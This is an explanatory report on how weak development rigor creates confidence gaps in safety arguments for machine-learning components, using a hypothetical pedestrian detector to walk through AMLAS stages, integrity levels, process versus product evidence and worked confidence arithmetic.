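# Weak Development Rigor and Confidence Gaps in Safety Arguments for Machine-Learning Components

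## Assurance cases, machine-learning components and development rigor

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Regulators of railways, aircraft and medical devices often want one before they certify a system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition that ties the argument to one application in one operating environment, so a good case for a car on public roads does not show that the same car is safe on a farm track. The main alternative is a prescriptive standard, under which the developer follows a set process that is trusted to generate the evidence of safety.

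### The parts of a case

The argument has a single top-level claim, supported by sub-claims, which may have sub-claims of their own. The lowest claims, called leaf claims, rest directly on evidence such as test reports, analyses and review records. A claim is a statement about the world that is true or false, while evidence is an observation or measurement that somebody has to judge good enough or not for the claim it supports.

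*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives a small example from software testing, in which the main claim is that a test process is sound. Three sub-claims support it: the test oracle (the means of judging whether each test outcome is correct) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software that will go into service. Even if all three are true, the main claim follows only if nothing else could make the process unsound. This extra condition is the side-claim, which states why the sub-claims are enough and needs its own evidence. To support the claim about the oracle, the engineers offer a record of its extensive validation against the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, even slightly, the record gives no information about the changed ones.

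Engineers often split a safety claim hazard by hazard, which works only if a side-claim holds: that they have found all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, also separate two claims that people tend to confuse at the lowest level of the argument. One is about "something measured", such as the tests reaching a certain coverage of the code, and the other is about "something useful", such as the code containing no unreachable parts. Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of what the measurement means, and that theory can be wrong even when the measurement is accurate.

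In much current practice, the step from sub-claims to claim is inductive, meaning that the sub-claims strongly suggest the claim without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the step to be deductive wherever possible, because an inductive step leaves a gap that can hide a safety flaw. Where engineers cannot close the gap yet, Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 manifesto recommends adding an unsupported side-claim that amounts to "something missing here", so that the gap stays visible. Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, takes safety arguments to be inductive in general, since a test that has not been performed might always refute what the performed ones suggest. The two positions are closer than they look, because the doubt that worries Graydon remains in a deductive argument but moves into the premises and side-claims, where a reviewer can find it.

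Two notations for drawing such arguments are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at the University of York in the 1990s, and its reference document is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A GSN diagram shows claims as rectangles called goals, the reasoning that connects them as parallelograms called strategies, and references to evidence as solutions, with further symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) produces much the same tree with plainer names, calling goals "claims" and strategies "arguments". The versions of CAE that Bloomfield and Rushby use show the side-claim separately, beside the argument step.

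### What differs when the component learns

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and an assessor can check the code against its specification. For some programs, a formal proof can settle whether the code satisfies the specification, though it won't reveal whether the specification itself describes the wrong behavior. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), writing about traditional systems such as flight controls, hold that confidence in a system is justified only with near-complete understanding of how it works.

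To build a machine-learning component that detects pedestrians, developers collect example images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and run an optimization that adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match the marks well enough. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, and probably nobody could do so completely. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend the component to do and the explicit requirements that they build and test it against. Developers often treat the missing part of the specification as implicit in the data. This is convenient for everyday inputs, but it gives an assessor very little basis for judging how the component handles rare events, which include most of the events that matter to safety.

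Developers can write down partial requirements, and AMLAS gives an example of one becoming more concrete. The vehicle-level requirement is that, at 50 meters from a crossing, the component shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. This is then refined into several requirements specific enough to test a model against, including locating the specified feature within 5 pixels of its actual position and identifying the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

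Taken literally, that last figure allows 7 wrong answers in every 100. A wrong answer from conventional software is a fault that must be fixed, but one from a learned component can be within specification, so developers must show in the safety argument why errors of that kind, at that rate, are tolerable. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70, though each counts as one error in an accuracy score. A detector can also run exactly as its developers built it, on working hardware, and still fail to detect a person.

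It is still possible to write a complete safety case for a machine-learning component. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for the learned pedestrian-detection component of an emergency-braking demonstrator. They followed AMLAS, whose process generates 34 evidence artifacts. The case was large even though the system ran only in a simulator and in a deliberately minimal set of operating conditions.

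### A pedestrian detector

In a hypothetical example of the same type of component, a supplier trains a neural network to detect pedestrians in images from a car's forward camera, and the car brakes based on the network's output. The network is intended for town streets, day and night, in dry weather and rain. A miss is a pedestrian in or near the car's path whom the network fails to report in time for the car to brake. The top-level claim is that the network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in these conditions.

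Four sub-claims support it:

- **Requirements.** The written requirements for the detector capture what the car needs from it.
- **Data.** The images used for training and testing represent the intended conditions, and their labels are correct.
- **Verification.** The trained detector meets its requirements on images that had no influence on its training.
- **Deployment.** The detector installed in the car, with that car's camera and computer, performs as the tested one did.

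The side-claim is that if all four of these hold, nothing else could push the miss rate to 1 in 1,000 or above. The structure simplifies the AMLAS stages and includes model training in the verification sub-claim.

The 1 in 1,000 figure applies only to the detector. A car might also have radar or an attentive driver, and Hawkins and colleagues would have engineers account for such help when deciding how strict the requirements for the learned component should be. The car's own safety case should address whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough for the car as a whole.

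### Development rigor and integrity levels

Development rigor is how thoroughly and verifiably a team specified, built, tested and documented a component. If a team labeled its images carefully but kept no record of who labeled them or how anyone checked the labels, an outsider has to trust the team's claim that the labeling was careful.

Rigor costs money, and safety standards use grades called integrity levels to set how much of it a function's risk requires. Graydon describes the usual sequence. Developers assess the system's risks, define safety requirements that reduce them, assign a level to each requirement or component, and then build and check the software with the rigor that level requires. Three families of levels recur in the literature.

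| Standard | Field | Levels, least to most demanding |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Programmable electronic systems in general | SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A to ASIL D |
| DO-178C | Airborne software | DAL E to DAL A |

In IEC 61508, the safety integrity level (SIL) determines whether the standard recommends against a given development activity, is neutral about it, recommends it or highly recommends it. Developers who skip a highly recommended activity must justify the omission to their assessors. The standard also assigns failure rates to its levels. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 corresponds to a rate between one dangerous failure per hundred million hours and one per billion hours.

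This double role makes the levels ambiguous. Graydon finds that one label can express at least three things: how much confidence a system's safety claim needs, how much confidence a component needs, and roughly how much confidence the evidence gathered at that level deserves. The first two are requirements, while the third is an assessment of what the developers have delivered, and writing "SIL 3" in a component's plan does not establish it. It is also difficult to determine what these standards require of machine learning, because they were developed with hand-written software in mind.

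### Process evidence and product evidence

Process evidence is about how people made a component, and product evidence is about how the finished component behaves. Both can support each of the detector's sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Process evidence | Product evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Record of a review by domain experts | Track trials in which the detector meets its requirements and the car stops in time |
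| Data | Log of where the images came from and who labeled them | Miss rates broken down by light and weather |
| Verification | Access records showing that the training team never had the verification images | Miss rate on those images |
| Deployment | Build records identifying the installed version | Results of integration tests in the car |

One reason to care how a detector was made, even if it finds the pedestrians, is that product evidence depends on the process behind it. The miss rate on the verification images is informative because those images had no influence on training, and only the access records show this. Graydon gives an example from ordinary software. If an organization's configuration management is slipshod, its testers may have tested the wrong version, and a clean test report then proves little about the version that ships. Hawkins and colleagues likewise ask for assurance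 of the data and the training process alongside the verification results.

The other answer is that no feasible amount of testing can by itself justify confidence in the very low failure rates that airliners need, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. Part of that confidence has to come from what assessors know about how the developers designed and checked the software.

Process evidence also has a weakness, because a careful team can still build a poor detector. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, object that judgments of a system's integrity level based on its compliance with a standard lack validation and calibration. Nobody has shown very precisely how many failures a given amount of process prevents.

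### The probability in a claim and confidence in the claim

The detector's top-level claim includes a probability, 1 in 1,000. The claim itself is still either true or false, and an assessor can believe it more or less strongly. That degree of belief is confidence, which can also be expressed as a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the first kind of probability internal to the argument and the second external.

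Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If such predictions have been wrong 1 time in 20, a listener can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, which is separate from what the forecast predicts.

Mixing the two up misleads in a predictable direction. Suppose an executive reads "misses fewer than 1 in 1,000" and concludes that the detector is 99.9% certain to be acceptable. The assessor, meanwhile, is only 90% confident in the claim. She sees a 10% chance that some verification images leaked into the training set, in which case she would expect a true miss rate of about 1 in 20. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Taking the claimed rate at its limit, the miss rate that she should expect overall is

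0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059,

or about 6 in 1,000, six times the number in the claim. Most of that total comes from the possibility that the claim is false. If the supplier improves the detector until the claimed rate is 1 in 2,000, the expected rate barely moves, to 0.00545. If the supplier instead finds evidence that halves the doubt about the leak, the expected rate drops to 0.00345. An executive who looks only at the number in the claim would pay for the wrong work.

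The confidence gap is the shortfall between the confidence a claim needs and the confidence its support gives. If the car maker has decided it needs 95% confidence in the top-level claim, the assessor's 90% leaves a gap of 5 percentage points. A reader could not detect this gap from the claim's wording.

Experts' judgments can show the same effect. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 specialists to judge how likely a safety function was to fail when called on. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that the probability of failure was below 1 in 100, the limit for SIL 2, but their beliefs implied an average failure probability of about 1 in 100 because they gave a small probability to much worse values.

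The paper connects this result with safety assessors' habit of crediting a system with SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2. Similarly, at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, doubts about the quality of the software's development process led to a tenfold cut in the reliability claimed for the reactor's primary protection system.

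## How weak development practice weakens a safety argument

Doubts like those at Sizewell B can weaken a safety case in three ways. Weak development practice can remove a direct reason to believe that the developers avoided or caught faults. It can also remove the reason to trust other evidence, above all test results. And one bad practice can damage several sub-claims at once. The objection that only the finished product counts has force where a case cites good practice as a direct reason for belief, but much less where good practice is what makes a test result believable.

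### Faults that nobody tried to prevent

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) summarizes the approach of the automotive standard ISO 26262 as the principle that developers who work with adequate rigor can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The standard lists 83 software methods, and how strongly it recommends each one depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Some methods, such as coding guidelines, prevent faults. Verification and testing find faults so that developers can repair them, and fault-tolerance techniques stop the remaining faults from causing failures.

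A safety case can cite a method only if the developers used it. Suppose the pedestrian detector's supplier has one person label each image and nobody checks the labels. A more careful supplier would have a second person label the same images independently and would investigate every disagreement. It could then argue that wrong labels are rare because this process would have caught most of them. The first supplier's labels might be just as good, but it can't use that argument to support its sub-claim about data.

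With machine learning, even a careful team loses some of this support. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods developers could still apply, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable, even if people can understand the implementation. If there is a specification but people can't interpret the implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do, because reviewers can no longer inspect the logic or walk through it.

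That analysis is now mainly of historical interest, since newer documents address learned components directly. It is still relevant to the detector, whose specification is incomplete and whose weights can't be interpreted. If a method is missing from the detector's records, the team may have skipped it, or nobody may know how to apply it to a neural network. Only skipping it is a sign of weak rigor, but the safety claim lacks support either way. Because reviewers can't inspect the detector's logic, its safety case depends heavily on testing, so untrustworthy tests weaken it more.

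### Test results that nobody can vouch for

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) works through an argument about an air-to-air missile whose software must prevent a premature launch. The evidence for one software component consists of black-box tests, which check outputs without looking at the code, and a formal analysis of the component's possible states. The argument at first gives no reason to trust either, so the paper adds a second argument to support the tests. This argument claims that the testers were qualified and independent of the designers, that the tests covered every defined safety requirement and ran on the final code and the target hardware, and that the documentation links each requirement to its tests. The formal analysis needs similar support, because engineers make mistakes in proofs as they do in code, and a correct proof about a model is of little use if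 the model doesn't match the running software.

That second argument changes only how much the test report supports the claim, not the missile itself.

The leak that the assessor worried about is the clearest example for the detector. Suppose the network misses only 8 of 10,000 pedestrians in the verification images. Without access records to rule out a leak, that score gives her much less reason to believe the claim, even if no leak happened.

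### One bad practice, several damaged sub-claims

Suppose the supplier's written requirement is only that the network shall detect pedestrians in the road. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses almost the same wording as an example of a superficial requirement. Developers would have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of obstruction at which the network must still detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

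The supplier skips this work. The labelers receive no definition either, and most of them leave wheelchair users unmarked. The network learns from their labels not to detect wheelchair users. The same labelers then mark the verification images, so the scoring software finds no error when the network misses a wheelchair user in them. The requirements, data and verification sub-claims have all failed, but the records are consistent. An audit comparing the labels with the labeling instructions would find nothing wrong, and neither would a check of the verification score.

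A reviewer who discovers the vague requirement should lower her confidence in three sub-claims and stop treating the agreement between the labels and the test score as confirmation. Poor version control can also weaken more than one sub-claim. If nobody recorded which network the testers ran or which one the factory installed, the verification and deployment sub-claims are both in doubt.

Shared causes also weaken redundancy. The missile's design uses two different interlock components to make a premature launch less likely, but Habli and colleagues note that such designs reduce the chance of failure only if the components are diverse enough. If one team wrote both from the same mistaken requirement, the second component would add little protection. How much a shared cause should lower confidence in the top-level claim depends on how the sub-claims combine.

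### What the machine-learning standards ask for

Standards bodies and regulators have begun to write rules for learned components, and most of this work is unfinished as of October 2026.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification for road vehicles. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) list it among the first standards on AI and safety, all of which require developers to compile an assurance argument. They think developers have to show that the chosen AI technology is good enough for the particular use, not merely tick off a long list of requirements. Salay and Czarnecki describe the older ISO 26262 safety case largely as an argument that developers followed the prescribed steps with adequate rigor. In the newer kind of argument, rigor is one premise among several, and developers have to explain what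 it contributes.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers indicators that developers monitor after release to check that the safety argument still holds. In an example from Locherer and colleagues, a person-detection system raises an alarm after a set number of missed detections in successive frames, perhaps five, and engineers then look for the gap in the argument. EU law requires outside organizations called notified bodies to assess machinery safety components that use machine learning, but Locherer and colleagues find that these bodies still lack concrete, systematic methods that they accept for this assessment.

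Aviation is moving more slowly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*). EASA presents the proposal as a response to the requirements of the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency planned a second notice for 2026 to include this general framework in the rules for particular aviation domains.

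The technical demands come from EASA's earlier guidance, which *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) summarizes. The guidance centers on learning assurance, the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new and disturbed inputs. Several of the objectives correspond closely to the detector's sub-claims. Applicants must define what good data and correct labels are and check the data against that definition. They must also measure performance on independent data that reflects operational conditions and show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade it.

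Aviation needed new objectives partly because an older measure of thoroughness for conventional software, how much of the code the tests exercise, does not work for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. A supplier could therefore truthfully report full coverage after almost no testing.

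The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. Their August 2025 slide presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments from the committee's first ballot and gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The August 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labeled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards. The objectives it set and the records it required depended on how badly a failure would affect safety.

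That draft also stopped at DAL C, the middle of the five levels for airborne software. EASA likewise intends to refuse learned components at DAL A and B at first, even from a supplier that meets every objective, because operators have little experience with them and engineers have no accepted techniques for assuring them. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a lower starting point in the United States, where Collins Aerospace and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on acceptable evidence for a small neural network that advises pilots on cruising altitude. They deliberately chose a DAL D function with the pilot always in the loop, and the network had to meet all the assurance requirements for that level.

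### Matching confidence to risk

These documents share the idea that confidence should be proportionate to risk. Habli and colleagues state more precisely that once engineers can no longer demonstrate a failure rate directly, they have to argue from how well they know the software, and the resulting confidence must match the failure rate that the function requires. The safety argument then determines how much rigor each development activity needs. The more confidence a claim needs from a piece of evidence, the more demanding the process that produces it must be, while activities that matter little to the argument can be less rigorous.

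In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA considers the degree of reliance on a tool as well as the risk. It suggests that an AI-based tool used by aviation organizations may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that the tool should be qualified to a suitable level if a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without that verification. The same test applies to software that the detector's supplier uses to draft labels. Faults in the software matter little if people check every label, but if the drafts go straight into the verification set, the miss rate is only as trustworthy as the software.

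Autonomous systems may not yet be able to meet this standard where the risk is high. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) trace the uncertainty in assurance arguments for such systems to its causes. They find gaps that engineers must close before these systems reach integrity comparable with that of conventional safety-critical systems. They claim only that their proposed extensions, used together, may help reduce the gaps.

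### The case for judging only the product

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft of ARP6983/ED-324 emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the system that flies. The FAA would rather have applicants set requirements for the trained model, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

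Critics of process-based standards have made similar arguments for decades. A car hits a pedestrian because of what the detector does, regardless of its paperwork. The critics also doubt that a prescribed process reliably lowers the failure rate. In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asked what evidence there was that risk varies with the level of rigor. His answer, quoted by Habli and colleagues, was that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not regard this answer as conclusive. They also quote Redmill, who observed in 2000 that the processes assigned to each SIL came from value judgments, and that a team could follow them carefully without achieving the SIL. IEC 61508 attaches failure rates to its levels, but DO-178B, the predecessor of the current airborne software standard, states that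 developing software to a level does not imply a failure rate.

Some evidence points the other way. Ladkin (2005) reported that he, McDermid and two other specialists had agreed in 2004 that good practice at the time delivered software with fewer than one defect per thousand lines. Hatton, using a stringent method for the C language, had achieved about 0.24 per thousand executable lines. These rates are low, but they don't settle McDermid's question, because a defect can cause a failure every hour or never, and there is no comparison with teams that worked less carefully.

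Rushby (2014) argued that the comparison the critics want is impossible for the most critical software. The required quality is so high that nobody expects to find faults after construction or failures in operation, so researchers can't evaluate a standard by counting either. He proposed that assessors treat compliance with a standard as a source of confidence that the software has no faults at all, and derive a cautious prediction of failure-free operation from that confidence. This is a good argument for flight controls, but it helps the detector's supplier much less, because nobody believes the detector is free of faults in this sense. The supplier's claim allows for misses, and misses at around 1 in 1,000 are common enough to count, so researchers could check whether carefully developed detectors miss fewer people.

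Practitioners still argue about how development process relates to code reliability. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), an exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones described the link between process and reliable code as a belief and turned to the evidence for it. One participant pointed to Tokeneer, an access-control system of about 10,000 lines that its developers had tried to make free of bugs, and recalled that only two bugs had been found since. One carefully built system is not enough to demonstrate a relationship between process and failure rate.

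### Why product evidence still needs a process

The dispute about process matters more because testing cannot settle the question. According to Habli and colleagues, statistical testing before release can only demonstrate failure rates down to roughly one per thousand to one per ten thousand hours, whereas DAL A software corresponds to one per billion flying hours. They cite Butler and Finelli's estimate that demonstrating the DAL A figure by testing would take 114,155 years.

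This limit matters a great deal for airliners but less for the detector considered alone, because a supplier could plausibly collect enough images to test a claim of 1 in 1,000. The case for judging the detector by the finished product is therefore much stronger than the case for judging flight controls that way.

The detector's test result still depends on how people selected the images. Burton explains this mathematically. The failure rate that matters weights each input by how often it occurs in operation, while the measured rate counts failures among the test inputs. The two rates agree only if the test inputs occur in roughly the same proportions as real ones, and nobody knows the real proportions exactly for a complex environment.

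Suppose that the network misses 2 in 100 pedestrians on rainy nights and 5 in 10,000 in all other conditions, and that 10% of the pedestrians whom the car meets appear on rainy nights. (The figures are again invented.) The supplier found rainy nights unpleasant to film, so they supply only 1% of the pedestrians in the verification images. The measured miss rate would then be about

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0007,

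which is inside the claim of 1 in 1,000. On the road, the miss rate would be about

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00245,

which is more than twice the claimed limit. The supplier reported its measurement honestly, and the score alone would not reveal the problem. A record of how the team chose its images would.

The car maker could run its own test instead of relying on the supplier. That would be an improvement, but the new result would depend on how the car maker chose its images, labeled them and kept them from the supplier. Every test result depends on the process that produced it. Even the FAA's list of model properties includes the completeness of the developers' data, which is partly a fact about development.

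Burton concludes that measuring a learned component's failure rate directly will typically not be enough, and that developers also need evidence about the weaknesses inside the model and what triggers them. Habli and colleagues offer a workable structure in which safety claims rest on evidence about the product, and each item of that evidence has its own argument showing that the process behind it was trustworthy. A supplier that adopts this structure has to accept that a test with contaminated data is a bad test, which McDermid's criticism gives no reason to deny. It doesn't have to believe that SIL 3 processes produce SIL 3 failure rates.

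### Undermining a claim and refuting it

When the assessor asks for the access records and learns that none exist, her confidence in the top-level claim might drop from 90% to 60%, although she has learned nothing about whether the detector misses more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The missing records undermine the claim by weakening its support. To refute it, she would need evidence that the miss rate is too high, such as a well-run track trial in which the detector missed 40 of 2,000 pedestrians when the claim allows about 2. The assurance literature uses the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, which covers both the missing records and the trial result.

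A manager who treats missing development records as proof that a detector is dangerous may pay to retrain a network that was fine. A supplier may make the opposite mistake by replying that nobody has shown the detector to be unsafe. That reply is true, but it is not evidence of safety, and the party claiming safety has to provide that evidence.

Weak rigor can also be evidence that the component itself is flawed, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well process quality predicts product quality, which is disputed. Anyone who doubts that a good process leads to a good product should be equally cautious about inferring a bad product from a bad process. The inference is safer when a known mechanism connects the practice to failures. Burton describes one in which limitations in the training data cause weaknesses in the model, which lead to wrong outputs when particular inputs trigger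 them. For example, labels that leave out wheelchair users give a specific reason to expect the detector to miss them, whereas a badly organized document archive gives little reason to expect missed detections.

A supplier may work carefully without recording it. Suppose one supplier lets verification images into the training set, while another carefully keeps them separate but never logs who has access. Neither can give the assessor any records, so she can't tell the two apart and has to give their test results the same low weight.

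She can often learn more by looking for traces that careful work leaves by accident, such as file server timestamps and invoices from labeling contractors. She can also have experts relabel a random sample of images, whatever the records say. If the careful supplier recovers this evidence, it regains much of the lost support without changing the network, whereas the supplier with the leak needs at least new verification images. If good work would almost certainly have left traces and there are none, that is some evidence that nobody did the work.

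Good records of poor work can be more useful to a safety assessor than good work without records. If a log shows exactly which 300 verification images leaked into training, the assessor can remove them and recalculate the miss rate on the rest. She can't make that correction for a careful team that kept no logs. If that team's detector misses somebody in service, the engineers also won't be able to trace the installed network back to the data and training run that produced it.

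## Finding the gaps, stage by stage

An assessor notices a missing record only if she knows which records should exist. AMLAS lists them for machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. For each stage, they specify the documents developers should produce and a reusable pattern for the argument that connects them. They wrote AMLAS for people building a safety case, but people judging one can use it too.

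At each stage, the assessor can go through the same steps:

1. Write down the claim that the stage supports and the documents that AMLAS expects for it.
2. Check that each document exists, dates from the time of the work and refers to the right version of the detector.
3. Ask who produced it, how, and how independent they were.
4. Compare each requirement as written with the test offered in support of it, and redo the arithmetic.
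5. Record every doubt that remains, together with the claim it affects.

Missing documents turn up quickly. Most of the effort goes into documents that exist and look complete.

The scoping stage defines what the component must do to keep the whole system safe. The AMLAS pattern includes an explicit assumption that the system's engineers have identified these requirements correctly. The safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, every later stage can still go well, and the detector's own safety case will not show the gap.

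### Requirements

Under AMLAS, engineers write safety requirements and provide evidence that these are the right ones. The evidence usually comes from a review by domain experts, or from a simulation in which engineers give the system a component that meets the requirements and observe how the system behaves. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness (how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data).

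The typical sign of careless work is a number that nobody can trace to a hazard. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive a traceable number for a component that detects stop signs. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car meets, how many video frames show each sign and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. From these, they require the component to detect the sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 meters, with further limits on false detections and position errors.

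The example then replaces all three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. It can stay high while one of these gets worse, so Paterson and colleagues want developers to show that meeting the threshold also satisfies the three original requirements. An assessor should ask to see that demonstration, because a hurried team is likely to skip it.

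The pedestrian detector has a similar problem with its units. Its top-level claim is stated per pedestrian, but tests are scored per frame. Suppose each pedestrian is in view for 20 frames and the network misses 5% of all frames. If the misses fall at random, the chance of missing one person in all 20 frames is 0.05²⁰, effectively zero. If instead the network misses 1 person in 20 in every frame and always detects the rest, the frame score is the same, but the miss rate per pedestrian is 5%, fifty times the claimed limit. A supplier who writes the requirement in frames and never explains the conversion weakens the requirements sub-claim, even if the frame score is good.

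Careful teams can find this stage hard too. Paterson and colleagues report that scoping and requirements were a significant challenge when researchers applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses for treating sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's output could lead to them.

### Data

Developers following AMLAS write requirements for the data under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Relevance means the data matches the intended conditions, and completeness means it covers the variations in those conditions. Accuracy includes correct labels, and balance concerns how many examples of each kind the data contains. The developers also justify these requirements in a report, log how they collected and processed the data, and check the finished datasets against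 the requirements.

Careless work on relevance often begins with convenient images from somewhere else. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team removes irrelevant signs. A reviewer could object that this isn't enough, because Germans drive on the right and the remaining signs will often be on the opposite side of the road from where they would be in Britain. She can raise this objection only because the log records where the images came from.

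To illustrate data completeness, Hawkins and colleagues describe a road-sign classifier with 43 types of sign, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 degrees of obstruction, which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might reveal that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. They accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination, but they want a record of the missing ones and an explanation of why each gap is tolerable. A careless team will often have a large dataset but no such record.

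Bad labels are harder to see, because the training and test labels usually come from the same people. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which researchers first used the majority vote of three specialists as the label, then had the same specialists adjudicate their disagreements. With the adjudicated labels, the same model's measured errors fell by 30% in relative terms. An assessor can look for this problem by asking how labelers resolved disagreements. If the developers say there were none, probably nobody compared the labels.

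Counting the examples from each group reveals poor balance in a dataset. In DeepMind's data for predicting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were male, although doctors would use the model for women too. Such a model's overall accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy for women.

All of these faults weaken the data sub-claim. They can also weaken the verification sub-claim, because the AMLAS data stage produces both the training and verification images.

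### Learning

The main document from the learning stage is the model development log. It should record what the developers tried and why they chose the model type, settings and software tools. Results on an internal test set, which the developers may use to compare candidate models, accompany the log.

A careless team tries many variants, keeps the best and logs only that one, leaving out the rejected candidates and the reasons for the choice. The winner's internal score is also likely to be too high, since some of its lead over the others will be luck. A sharp drop from the internal score to the verification score suggests that the model has fitted peculiarities of the development data, or that test images have leaked into that data.

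The assessor should look especially for choices that trade one danger against another. A detector reports a pedestrian when its internal score passes a threshold, and lowering the threshold generally produces fewer misses and more false alarms. If the log contains no reason for the threshold, a programmer may have made a safety decision without noticing. Borg and colleagues found a less obvious case in the formula their software used to pick the best model. By default, the formula put 90% of the weight on an average over increasingly strict tests of how well the predicted boxes fit. A team that keeps such a default also accepts its weighting of what matters in a model. Borg and colleagues replaced the formula with a simpler one that people could interpret.

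In the detector's case, model training falls under the verification sub-claim, so an empty development log weakens that one.

### Verification

AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement and a log showing how the team kept the verification data away from the developers. The expected degree of independence depends on how critical the model is, and may extend to separate teams or organizations. The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic situations in which the model could fail.

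They hide the data because of a problem specific to machine learning. Developers who know that the network fails on a particular image can train it until it passes on that image without removing the general weakness. The retest would then make the weakness appear fixed.

Careless verification often splits a single set of images at random into training and test data. Neighboring video frames can then end up in both, so the network is tested on near copies of the images it learned from. Warning signs include a verification score almost identical to the training score, a dataset with no difficult scenes, and a requirement with no test result. Mathematical proofs need scrutiny too. Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving the output for one image stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 does little to show how the network will behave in rain.

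A team can also follow AMLAS faithfully and leave a gap here. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete and will tend to contain too many difficult cases. Such data is good for finding failures, but it makes the miss rate look too high, the opposite of the error caused by too few rainy nights. The detector's supplier therefore needs a second test set with realistic proportions, or at least needs to know those proportions well enough to reweight the results. An assessor who receives a single verification score should ask which kind of test produced it.

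The guidance deliberately leaves some claims in the verification pattern undeveloped. These include the claims that the test computer and environment sufficiently represent the real ones, and that any mathematical model used in a proof represents the trained network. They are good places to look for gaps, because a team filling in the template may leave them undeveloped too.

### Deployment

Under the 2021 guidance, developers should run integration tests and keep a log of the component's erroneous behavior. Paterson and colleagues add a log of deployment assumptions about the hardware, the supporting software and the inputs the model is likely to receive. They also add a check that the real platform satisfies these assumptions.

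In the example, the developers train the network with one software library, but the car's computer needs a lighter one that stores the weights less precisely. The installed network therefore differs slightly from the tested one, so the team reruns the verification tests on the car's hardware. A careless supplier would resubmit the original results. The assessor can catch this by comparing the version and hardware recorded in the test report with those in the car.

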